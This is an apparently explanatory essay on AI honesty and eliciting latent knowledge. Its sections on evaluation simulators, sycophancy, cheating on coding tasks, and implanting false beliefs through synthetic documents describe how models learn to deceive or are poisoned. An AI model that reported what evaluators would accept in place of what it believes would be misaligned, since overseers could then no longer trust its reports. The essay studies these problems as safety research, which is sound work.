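In the weather reporter's case, no instrument records sunshine. The developers could still reward answers about sunshine by comparing them with their own best guesses, but some guesses would be wrong. Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistake *learnable* if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. They prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

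For example, suppose the developers assume that every dry day is sunny. The weather reporter is told that a day was dry and cool, and works out a 90 per cent chance that it was overcast. It would earn 0 for answering "overcast" and 1 for answering "sunny", so it gets the highest reward by saying something it does not believe.

Random mistakes need not have this effect. Suppose instead that the developers find out the truth but record it wrongly one time in ten. If the agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it was overcast, it should expect them to record "overcast" with probability

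0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The honest answer still earns the most.

This theorem applies to agents that get the best possible reward. A real model falls short of that, which may make it more honest if it fails to learn the evaluator's errors. The proof also covers only questions that the evaluator scored. The agent's answers to other questions depend on how its behaviour generalises.

### Evaluators who make no mistakes in training

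Scoring only answers that the evaluator is certain to judge correctly may not solve the problem. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to say whether computer code works, using training examples that a human engineer has labeled correctly. The model might learn to predict whether code works or whether the engineer would say it does. Either prediction would earn full marks in training, but the two would differ on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

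Their main theorem generalises this example. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If training favours no agent over another that is equally capable on the training cases, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares the goals of saying what is true and matching the evaluator. The same behaviour is best for both goals in every training situation, so the scores cannot rule out either.

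The theorem depends heavily on the premise of indifference. By the formal definition, training is indifferent between two agents if it may produce either one "for all the developers know". The premise can therefore hold even if the training method strongly favours honest agents, as long as the developers don't know that it does. Given the premise, the conclusion follows quickly, because an evaluation simulator is one of the agents that do equally well. The theorem shows that feedback alone cannot exclude the simulator, but it gives no probability that training will produce one.

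Experiments by Mingard and colleagues showed that neural networks usually learn simple rules from among those that fit their training data. If researchers knew that this bias favoured honest reporters, the premise would be false and the theorem would no longer apply.

### Which reporter is simpler?

Christiano and colleagues give a reason to expect the direct translator to be simpler than the human simulator. The translator needs only a kind of dictionary connecting each human concept to something in the predictor, while the simulator needs a complete account of how people interpret what they see. If developers only wanted to ask about diamonds, the dictionary could be very short.

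But the length of the dictionary depends on the predictor. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the reporter can check each point in the room for a diamond. If it represents only atoms, or uses concepts that people don't have, the dictionary has to be longer. The human simulator stays the same size, because it depends only on how people think. If the predictor is large and strange enough, an honest reporter would be more complicated than the human simulator.

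If a rule's initial probability halves with every extra bit needed to describe it, a direct translator 20 bits shorter than the human simulator starts out 2²⁰, or about a million, times as probable. The simulator has the same advantage if it is the shorter one by 20 bits. A preference for simplicity might therefore solve the problem or make it much worse.

Developers could also penalise reporters for using a lot of computation. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions, whereas the human simulator must work through a person's reasoning for each question. Christiano and colleagues find this more promising, although looking up an answer in a huge predictor might also take a lot of computation. They then consider penalising a reporter for relying on results the predictor computes late, since it generates the predicted footage last.

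They found a problem with that idea too. A thief might tamper with the camera so thoroughly that nobody will notice anything, but not yet have taken the diamond. At that point, the predictor has already computed that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A dishonest reporter could therefore answer "the diamond is safe" before an honest one could answer.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal as soon as they could imagine a predictor that defeated it. Their counterexamples don't show how often such predictors occur. Language models learn from human writing, so they may share many human concepts, which would make translation easier. But they also learn to predict what people would say, so much of the human simulator already exists before anyone trains a reporter. This weakens the argument that honesty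 is simpler, because that argument depends on the reporter having to build the simulator itself.

### Experiments on harder questions

Researchers can't score a model's answers to questions that nobody can answer. As a substitute, they train the model on one set of questions and test it on a different set whose answers they know but did not use in training.

The Generalization Analogies benchmark of 2023 trained models based on Meta's LLaMA to choose the better of two responses to an instruction, then tested them in 69 new settings. To distinguish a failure to apply an ability from a lack of it, the researchers compared each result with what the model could do after training directly on the new setting. When the new questions were harder or in another language, the models chose correctly on about 85 per cent of the questions within their ability. In one such test, the models were trained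 on arithmetic and tested on university mathematics.

A second group of tests checked whether the models had learned to judge how well a response followed the instruction, or only to recognise something that usually goes with it. These tests covered common misconceptions and *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear. The models scored 53 per cent, about the same as chance. They seemed to favour responses that resembled ordinary internet text. Larger models did better on the first group of tests but not on the second.

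The second group is more relevant to honesty. Someone able to check a university mathematics problem would accept the correct answer, so an honest model and an evaluation simulator would both give it. Their answers differ only where the evaluator would be wrong, as often happens with common misconceptions. Success on harder questions is good evidence that a skill carries over, but it does little to show whether the model is honest or an evaluation simulator.

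In the same year, Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones. The strong models often did better than their teachers, a result called *weak-to-strong generalisation*. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, connect this with the preference for simple rules. If a model already has a clear concept of the task, doing the task correctly may be a simpler way to fit the labels than copying the teacher's scattered mistakes. They cite as support Burns and colleagues' finding that extra training on unlabelled material from the task made the strong models more accurate.

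These models were therefore more accurate than the ideal agents in Friedl's theorem, which would copy every mistake they could predict. But the models still copied some of their teachers' errors. Harris and colleagues expect systematic errors to be the hardest to avoid, because "agree with the user" is also a simple rule and earns a lot of reward.

### Telling the model how reliable its evaluator is

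Harris and colleagues try to exploit a model's tendency to fit its evaluator. They describe the evaluator in each training prompt, then describe an ideal evaluator when they use the model. Even an evaluation simulator should give true answers if it simulates someone who is never wrong.

In one test, researchers gave a small open model one-digit addition problems, each with a user's answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for disagreeing and between 0.5 and 1.5 for agreeing, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. Agreeing therefore sometimes brought a higher reward than answering correctly. Each prompt stated the evaluator's suggestibility. After training, the researchers set it to zero, a value the training prompts had never included.

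Models trained with the descriptions wrongly accepted answers at an average rate of 21.6 per cent, compared with 47.9 per cent for models trained without them. Their average accuracy was 73.8 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent. These averages combine six training runs that worked well with three in which the model never stopped agreeing with the user.

A second test trained models on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked them for unbiased ones. Of the articles they wrote, 64.8 per cent were even-handed, compared with 49.8 per cent when the training articles had no labels. A model that had never trained on the slanted articles reached 82 per cent, so the labels prevented only part of the bias that training on them caused.

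The method is promising where developers know how their evaluators go wrong. On a question no one can answer, the model would have to infer from its experience of unreliable evaluators what an ideal one would say, and the developers couldn't check whether it was right.

### Does training on checkable problems help elsewhere?

Developers now train models heavily on mathematics and programming because a program can check the results. If this made models more accurate in general, it would also help with questions nobody can check. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how far the gains spread. They trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. They rewarded some copies for answers that matched a known solution. They rewarded others using a *reward model*, which predicts how much people would like a response and is not given the solution.

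| Training | Mathematics | Code | Science | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Many subjects, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

The numbers are percentages on the MATH500, HumanEval, GPQA-Diamond and AlpacaEval 2 tests. Training on mathematics greatly improved programming, although the training prompts contained almost no code. Mathematics training made no difference on the difficult science questions, and training on checked answers from many subjects lowered the science score. The improvement in science after training on conversation may not be reliable, because the scores with two smaller reward models were 41.9 and 42.9.

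Surprisingly, rewarding models for well-liked conversation improved their mathematics almost as much as rewarding them for correct mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already contain information about correctness and sound reasoning. Their error analysis supports the view that the models reasoned better, since reasoning mistakes fell from 26.6 per cent to about 20 per cent and badly formatted answers were rare throughout.

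Other studies found transfer within mathematics. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), a model trained only on school-level word problems improved from 45.5 to 51.2 per cent on harder problems when training checked its reasoning as well as its answers. It levelled off at about 47 per cent when training checked only the answers, and fell to 41.4 per cent with no checks. But such gains can be misleading. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a rise from 13 to 55 per cent on the same test after a model learned from worked examples, but the original score was low largely because the model did not write its answers in the required form. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 65 per cent.

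All these tests have known answers except the conversation test, where another model judged which response was better. A high score there shows that the judge preferred the responses, which could still be false. This is hard to avoid because, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains, researchers cannot directly measure how well training carries over to a task if they can't evaluate performance on it. They can test the transfer on tasks that seem similar, but then they need a reason to think the similarity matters.

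### Looking for truth without labels

Researchers may be able to avoid relying on a model's reports by reading its beliefs from its activations. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search*, which trains a probe without telling it which answers are true. Each question appears twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The researchers record the activations for both versions and subtract the average for each word, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, *p*₊ for "Yes" and *p*₋ for "No". Training minimises

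(*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory answers. The second is small when the probe confidently rejects at least one answer. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. The method uses no human labels, so it cannot learn mistakes from them. In early tests on ten datasets, it was more accurate than asking the model.

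Properties other than truth can pass this test, which is the weakness Levinstein and Herrmann identified in coherence. "The answer most people would give" fits the formula as well as the truth does, so a probe could find the human simulator's answer instead. Swapping all of the probe's true and false labels also leaves the formula's penalty unchanged, so someone still has to decide which label means true.

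The problem occurs in practice. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 demonstration in which the probe detected whether an answer agreed with a character in the prompt. Canavan and colleagues then tested a wider range of methods, including some that use labels only for easy questions. In earlier studies, training on easy questions had often improved accuracy on harder ones. One of the methods was a probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it would also recognise correct solutions to mathematics problems.

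They changed the test material in ways that they expect to be common in real use:

- **Distracting features.** Some answers had extra punctuation or the approval of a character in the prompt. Other tests used political statements, which differ both in accuracy and in political leaning.
- **Unbalanced examples.** In a search for malicious computer commands, 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were harmless.
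- **Questions without a definite answer.** The researchers mixed mathematics problems with opinions about politics, to which a good method should give an intermediate score.

No method consistently did well on any of these. On the political statements, most methods were much better at detecting political leaning than accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy. Combining several probes, or using labelled easy questions together with unlabelled hard ones, sometimes helped. The tests used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which are well behind current systems. Canavan and colleagues also used the correct answers to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true". That is impossible when the answer is unknown, so these methods might do even worse in real use.

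### Reading a belief that the model does not report

Probes can do better when researchers have reliable labels for some cases. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts without Bob could often find the correct answer in the activations when Bob was present and the model answered incorrectly.

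This is direct evidence that a model can represent the truth while reporting something else. It is also an easier case than the guarded vault. The researchers produced the false reports by briefly training the model further, which may have left most of its knowledge as it was. They also knew the correct answers, so they could check that the probe had found them.

A yes-or-no probe can detect only the property it was trained to detect. *Activation oracles*, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues described in 2025, are more flexible. They are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. A researcher could ask an oracle whether the diamond is still in the vault without first building a probe for diamonds.

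However, an activation oracle is itself a trained reporter. Its developers score its answers on questions where they know what the activations contain, so it could learn either to describe the activations or to say what its developers would find plausible. Friedl and colleagues' argument therefore applies to the oracle too, unless something other than its scores makes it more likely to learn to describe the activations.

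Reading activations could still help with the original model, because the impossibility result covers only training that depends on the model's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such readings as feedback. For example, developers could reward a model when its answer matches what a probe finds in its activations. But the model could also earn that reward if its activations changed so that the probe's reading matched a false answer, so developers would need a way to tell whether the probe was still detecting the model's beliefs.

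## Can the training signal explain a true belief that it never rewarded?

Suppose a model gives an honest, true answer to a question that never affected its score. Training produced everything the model can do, so it can explain why the model gives that answer, but the explanation can leave out why the answer is true.

For example, someone asks a model for the slope of the line through the points (3, 5) and (7, 13), a pair that appears nowhere in its training data, and the model correctly answers 2. The model has a belief about this slope because training set its parameters, and they determine its answer to every question. This would explain a wrong answer equally well.

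The model believes that the slope is 2 because its training text contained the formula (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁), and learning to predict such text led it to use the formula. But that doesn't explain why the belief is true. If the text had consistently given the formula upside down, the model would have received a low penalty for predicting that version, and it would answer ½. To explain why the belief is true, we need a link between the fact and what training scored.

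### Links between a fact and the training signal

The training signal may be linked to an unrewarded fact because the fact helped produce the scored data. Sunshine, for example, warms the air and so affects the temperature readings in the weather reporter's training. We can test for such a link by asking whether the model would have believed something different if the fact had been different. On an overcast day, the readings would have changed, and a system that infers sunshine from them would have inferred cloud. The experiment with hidden cities came close to this test, because it used five cities and the distances in the training examples changed with the city.

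Another possible link is that people who knew the fact wrote the training text. If a library had opened a year later than it did, its website and histories of the town would have given the later year, and a model trained on them would have learned that year. The model's accuracy then depends on the writers'. If the writers would have believed the same thing whatever the facts were, so would the model, and explaining why its belief is true would require explaining why theirs is.

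A rule that the model learned for scored cases may also cover the unscored one. Suppose a model has learned how long stones take to fall from heights of up to 100 metres, and someone asks it about 150 metres. If gravity were weaker, all the times would have been longer, and the model would have learned a different rule and given a different answer. But if only the fall from 150 metres were different, the training data and the model's answer would have been the same, and the answer would have been false. The result of the test therefore depends on which possibility is more realistic. Gravity has no exception at 150 metres, so the model's belief does depend on the facts. A rule such as "this company always pays its debts" is much more likely to have an exception in the case nobody has seen.

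### When the fact could not have been different

As with 2 + 2 = 4, the test gives no information about the slope. Two other questions can replace it.

One question is whether the method that produced the belief also gives true answers in similar cases. A model that answered 2 to every question about slopes would be right about a line with slope 2 and wrong about almost all others. The other question is whether the model could easily have ended up with a different belief. Suppose half of all textbooks gave the slope formula upside down, and the model learned the correct version only because of the order in which it read them. The model would then have a perfectly reliable method by luck.

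Schechter's by-product explanation of logic does well on both questions if he is right that selection favoured general rules because they were accurate and took few resources. With a trained model, researchers can also test such an explanation by looking for the documents that led to an answer, or by changing the documents and training again.

### Tracing an answer to its documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared the documents that influenced models' answers to factual and reasoning questions. They gave 40 questions of each kind to each of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The factual questions included "What is the tallest mountain in the world?" The reasoning questions involved simple arithmetic, slopes or linear equations.

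The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Ruis and colleagues instead used an estimate. If *f* measures how probable the model makes an answer, the influence of document *x* is approximately

−∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*).

Here ∇*L*(*x*) is how the penalty on document *x* changes as the parameters change, *H* is a matrix describing how strongly the rest of the training data holds the parameters in place, and ∇*f* is how the answer's probability depends on the parameters. The formula estimates how far the parameters would move if the document were given slightly more weight, and how much that would change the answer's probability. To check this, the researchers removed the most influential documents from a smaller training set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell significantly more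 than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

They then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer. For the smaller model, the top 500 documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions, compared with 7.4 per cent of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, which was asked more obscure factual questions, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. A search of part of the collection found intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500, so the answers to the reasoning questions were not simply missing from the data.

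The documents that did influence the reasoning answers often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included some that explained how to calculate a slope, in mathematics or in code. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others. This was mostly not true of control questions that were worded similarly but needed no reasoning, so similar wording probably does not explain the overlap.

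These results suggest that models recall facts that people wrote down, but can solve a new problem with a rule learned from other problems. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) gives this distinction some further support. It reports that training a model first on abstract, rule-based data improves what it later learns from ordinary text, code and mathematics.

The evidence has gaps, however. The 5 million documents were a sample of the training data, so the most influential documents for the reasoning questions might not have been among them. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because the documents they found were so clearly relevant. The method also can't show why an answer is true. The researchers chose factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and they could trace wrong answers in the same way as right ones.

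### Does prediction favour correct mathematics?

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether a model that learns its rules from text would learn a false rule as easily as a true one. He trained small models from scratch on text that contradicted itself. His main collection contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, algebra and calculus, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random. In another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

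It is easy to overestimate a model's preference for the truth in this experiment. Suppose there are twelve possible wrong answers to a problem, and a model simply reproduces how often right and wrong answers occur. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one about 0.04. The right answer then beats any particular wrong answer, although the model has no preference between truth and error. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers and measured

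*P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(wrong)),

which is 0.5 for a model that only copies frequencies.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0 per cent of the probability. The correct solution won 87.4 per cent of comparisons with a single wrong solution, which would have suggested a much stronger preference. Smaller models showed no preference on the new measure. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, no size of model preferred the correct solution, and its share ranged from 43.5 to 48.8 per cent. Krestnikov found that the share fell below 50 mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter.

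When the errors were consistent, their frequency mattered a great deal. The model preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs when 60 per cent of solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 per cent of pairs when 80 per cent did. The main contrast between random and consistent errors also held in models with up to about 3 billion parameters.

The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution. It did somewhat worse than the correct rule, and Krestnikov could not explain why. He had proposed that models prefer truth because it is easier to compress, but withdrew this explanation after his controls failed to support it. The experiments cover simple mathematics and models far smaller than current ones, so they are weak evidence about how a leading model would handle the same text.

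The training signal seems to favour truth only indirectly. A sum usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so careless mistakes are scattered and the right answer is likely to appear more often than any single wrong one. It loses this advantage when everyone makes the same mistake. Judged by whether the model could easily have believed something else, its belief about slopes is true largely because the people who wrote about slopes agreed on the correct formula.

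### Truthful and untruthful authors

In ordinary text, the same author usually makes many claims, and someone who is wrong about one thing may be wrong about others. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models use this pattern. A model that must predict text from both a health agency and a conspiracy website predicts more accurately if it infers which kind of author wrote it. The researchers suggest that models group authors who tend to be truthful into a *persona*, a cluster with shared features such as a formal style. By "truthful" they mean consistent with what most experts believe.

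They tested this on an early chat model called Alpaca, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. A probe that read the model's activations after the question, but before any answer, predicted somewhat better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. They then trained the model on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. Human judges rated 58 per cent of its answers truthful, up from 31.7 per cent. Training on false answers reduced the figure to 6.7 per cent.

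The new training could not have taught the model the facts it needed for the test, so it must have changed which kind of answer the model tended to give. But it might have taught something simpler than truthfulness, such as a habit of answering "no". Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the share of true answers only from 54.2 to 59.4 per cent, well within the margin of error.

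In a second experiment, researchers invented authors who wrote equations with made-up symbols, and controlled how accurate each author was. For example, a symbol might really mean addition, so that 3 and 2 give 5, while authors who were wrong about it used subtraction and wrote 1. In one version, authors A and B were usually right about all four symbols and C was usually wrong. The model also read equations by four new authors, but these used only three of the symbols. When it had to continue a new author's equation with the fourth symbol, it gave the true answer for the author who had been right about the other three and the false answer for the one who had been wrong about them.

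In another version, A, B and C were each right about only two symbols, so no group of authors was reliable overall. The model then gave false answers even for the most truthful new author, because that author most resembled one who was wrong about the fourth symbol.

This counts as being right about something training never scored, because the model had never seen the truthful new author use the fourth symbol. But it had seen A and B use that symbol correctly. Joshi and colleagues say their hypothesis implies that models could not generalise to subjects where the training data contains no true statements. Probes also found both the true and the false answer in the model's activations, whichever author it was imitating. Grouping authors therefore helps a model choose between answers that people have given, but it doesn't explain how a model could be right where everybody was wrong or nobody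 had an opinion.

### How a direction for truth can arise

Joshi's invented authors had names that the model could learn. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can learn to separate true from false statements without any clue about the author. Each training example contains two statements, each a subject followed by an attribute, such as "the capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random.

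The first statement now helps to predict the second. After "Paris", the model should confidently expect "British". After a wrong capital such as "Rome", it should spread its probability over all the attributes. If there are very many attributes, noticing the difference lowers the average penalty on the last word by

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

This is 1 bit when half the examples are true, and only about 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are.

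The simplest model that learned this had a single layer. It works in the following steps.

1. The model memorises which attribute usually goes with each subject. When it reads "the capital of France", it adds a pattern of activations for "Paris" and subtracts the pattern for "the capital of France".
2. When it reads an attribute, it does the reverse. For "Paris", it adds the pattern for "the capital of France" and subtracts the pattern for "Paris".
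3. The model combines the two results. If the attribute is "Paris", the patterns cancel. If it is "Rome", the model has added patterns for "Paris" and "the capital of Italy" and subtracted patterns for "the capital of France" and "Rome", and nothing cancels.
4. The model divides all its activations by their overall size, a standard step called normalisation. After a true statement the overall size is small, so the prediction of the next attribute stays strong. After a false one the size is larger and the division weakens the prediction.

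If each pattern has size 1 and none overlap, the combination in step 3 has a squared size of 0 for "Paris" and 4 for "Rome". After normalisation, a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones.

In a version where all the parameters could change, the model memorised the attributes within about 1,000 training steps. The separation between true and false statements appeared suddenly after about 7,500. It emerged even when 99.9 per cent of the examples were true, but not when all of them were. A model of this kind apparently needs to see some false statements before it learns to represent the difference.

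The mechanism detects whether a statement agrees with what the model has memorised. Ravfogel and colleagues accordingly define a subject's true attribute in their experiment as the one that is frequent for that subject. If most of the text gave Rome as the capital of France, "Rome" would be the answer that cancels. If the text never gave a capital for some country, the model would have nothing to compare a claim with. It is hard to see how this mechanism alone could detect the truth about something the training text doesn't cover.

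Larger models behave in some ways as the theory predicts. When Ravfogel and colleagues put two false sentences before a factual one, Llama-3-8B gave the correct last word about a fifth to a quarter of the probability it gave after true sentences. Shifting the model's activations in the direction that separates true from false statements raised that probability again. The researchers do not claim that the larger model works in the same way as their small ones. They also trained each small model on only one kind of fact, so they did not test whether a single direction would work for several kinds.

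Their evidence that false statements occur together in ordinary text is also limited. In a collection of labelled news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But such labels normally record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report of several cancelled meetings could therefore contain many events labelled false and no false statements.

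### Beliefs implanted by false documents

If a model believes whatever agrees with its training text, researchers should be able to make it believe a falsehood by adding enough text that supports it. Slocum and colleagues did this with their claims about cake temperatures and gravity. For each claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true and had a language model generate about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict these documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

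The researchers gave the model tasks that never mentioned a claim and tested whether its belief in the claim survived pressure, including a debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. They also checked whether the model's internal representations of the claim resembled those of true statements.

Implanting beliefs through documents worked better on these measures than two simpler methods. Telling the model in its prompt that a claim was true affected its behaviour, but it often gave up the claim when challenged. Changing the parameters associated with a fact usually altered one consequence of it but not others. Beliefs implanted through documents generally survived the debates, and some models tried to convince their opponent. Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. One model considered both 350 °F and 450 °F, acknowledged that 350 °F was the usual advice,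 and still chose 450 °F.

How plausible a claim was made a large difference:

| Type of false claim | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Easily implanted |
| Event before the data ended | Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually implanted |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually implanted |
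| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under criticism |

An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model and trained probes to tell them apart. The probes identified most of the false claims, which suggests that the model represented them differently from real knowledge. But they failed on every claim about events after the training data ended, and on three of the five about earlier events.

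The obvious falsehoods were probably hard to implant because they conflict with much else that the model has learned. A change in the law of gravity would affect orbits, tides and the length of the year, and training had scored the model on text about all of these. Such connections give training another way to support a true belief, even one that no document states directly. But a claim has the fewest connections when nothing in the training text bears on it, and in the experiment the researchers found such claims the easiest to implant and the hardest to detect.

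The prediction penalty cannot explain why some implanted beliefs were true and others false. Training rewarded the model in the same way for predicting both sets of documents. One set led to true beliefs only because the researchers had chosen true claims for it. The false beliefs also fail the test described earlier, because a model trained on the cake documents would favour 450 °F whatever temperature was best for cakes.

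Slocum and colleagues report a result that fits poorly with the idea of truthful personas. They rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, and this made no clear difference to what the model believed. Consistency between documents and clear statements of the claim mattered more. This is not a strong test of Joshi's hypothesis, though, because the documents all agreed, and a model may only need to judge its sources when they disagree.

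Repeating a fact in training is also not always enough for a model to learn it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites evidence from Mayne and colleagues that models learn implanted facts imperfectly when the training documents contain negations.

### What documents lead models to expect of AI systems

Implanted documents can also be about AI systems, and a model that believes such a document may help make it true. For example, a document might say that future AI systems accept being switched off. If a model trained on it accepts being switched off for that reason, the description becomes true of that model. The belief matches the fact because it helped to produce the fact, as when a bank fails because its customers expect it to. This explanation only works for facts that the model's own behaviour affects.

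In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents have this effect. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions, one *aligned* (in line with what its developers want) and one *misaligned*. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own.

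For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers generated thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations. They generated no such documents for the other questions, which came from textbooks.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with related documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
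| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1 per cent of the training text. Those about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, which, unlike the effect of those about misaligned AI, carried over to the textbook questions. The difference partly remained after the models were trained as chat assistants. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained only on ordinary text. But after this training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one.

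One interpretation is the *persona selection model*, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) attributes to Marks and colleagues. On this view, a model learns many personas in its first stage of training, and later training brings out and refines one of them as the assistant. Documents about AI systems could then change the character that the model takes an assistant to have.

A model that chooses an action when answering a short question may not carry it out. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a larger test of the same documents. Researchers trained two copies of a model similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini, one on 230,000 documents about aligned AI and the other on 230,000 about misaligned AI. They then trained both, and a third copy that had seen neither set, to reason about mathematics and code.

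On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models differed in the expected order, but by less than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the two models trained on text about AI usually behaved similarly to each other and at least as well as the third. In tasks where the models acted on their own, such as programming problems they could solve only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. On some tests, the model trained on text about misaligned AI behaved best. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on text about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training, but say they have no good explanation.

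The two studies differ in ways that could matter. Tice and colleagues used many more documents and, in their main experiment, added them from the start of training, while OpenAI left out the safety training that a released model would receive. Other results from 2026 are also mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reports that some researchers found similar documents improved behaviour even after reinforcement learning, while others found weaker effects when models were under pressure to behave badly. In OpenAI's experiment, the documents changed what a model said an AI system would do much more than they changed what the model did, so its expectations would often have been wrong about its own behaviour.

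## Can a trained system be right about morality and philosophy?

Researchers can check what a model has learned about a board game or a hidden city because they know the answers, even if training never scored those answers. But informed people disagree about whether eating meat is wrong, and no later observation will settle the matter, so researchers cannot check a model's view on it in the same way. A similar problem arises for people, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether the origins of our moral beliefs leave us any reason to trust them.

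### Street's dilemma

*Realism about value* is the view that some facts about what is good, right or worth doing hold whatever anyone's attitudes are, even after full reflection. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists cannot explain how these facts are related to the evolution of our values. Her argument has four premises:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which value judgements people make.
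2. If realism is true, selection either had some relation to the independent truths about value or had none.
3. If it had none, most of our value judgements are probably false, unless there was an extraordinary coincidence.
4. If it had some, selection must have favoured ancestors who could recognise these truths. But a better scientific explanation of our judgements doesn't mention such truths at all.

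Street finds both outcomes unacceptable and concludes that we should give up realism.

For the first premise, Street points to judgements that people make in nearly every culture, such as that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Creatures that made the opposite judgements would have left few descendants. Street thinks selection influenced these judgements indirectly. It acted on inherited motivations, such as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its young, and these motivations later shaped the judgements people put into words. A male lion often kills cubs that are not his own, and their mother soon accepts him as a mate. If humans had evolved more like lions, they would presumably judge infanticide differently. Street's conclusion depends on such evolutionary accounts being roughly right, and she admits that they are speculative.

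Street illustrates the third premise with a boat bound for Bermuda that drifts with the wind and tides, and so could reach Bermuda only by chance. The obvious reply is that people can steer, because they reflect on their values and change them. Street answers that we can test a value judgement only against our other value judgements, together with ordinary facts, so if most of those judgements are wrong, we are just checking errors against other errors.

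Morality differs in an important way from logic, where Schechter could appeal to rules that preserve truth on any subject. Such a rule leads to a moral conclusion only from premises that include a moral one. Reflection has changed people's values, for instance by persuading many people that outsiders matter as much as their own group. But we can call that change an improvement only by relying on values we already hold.

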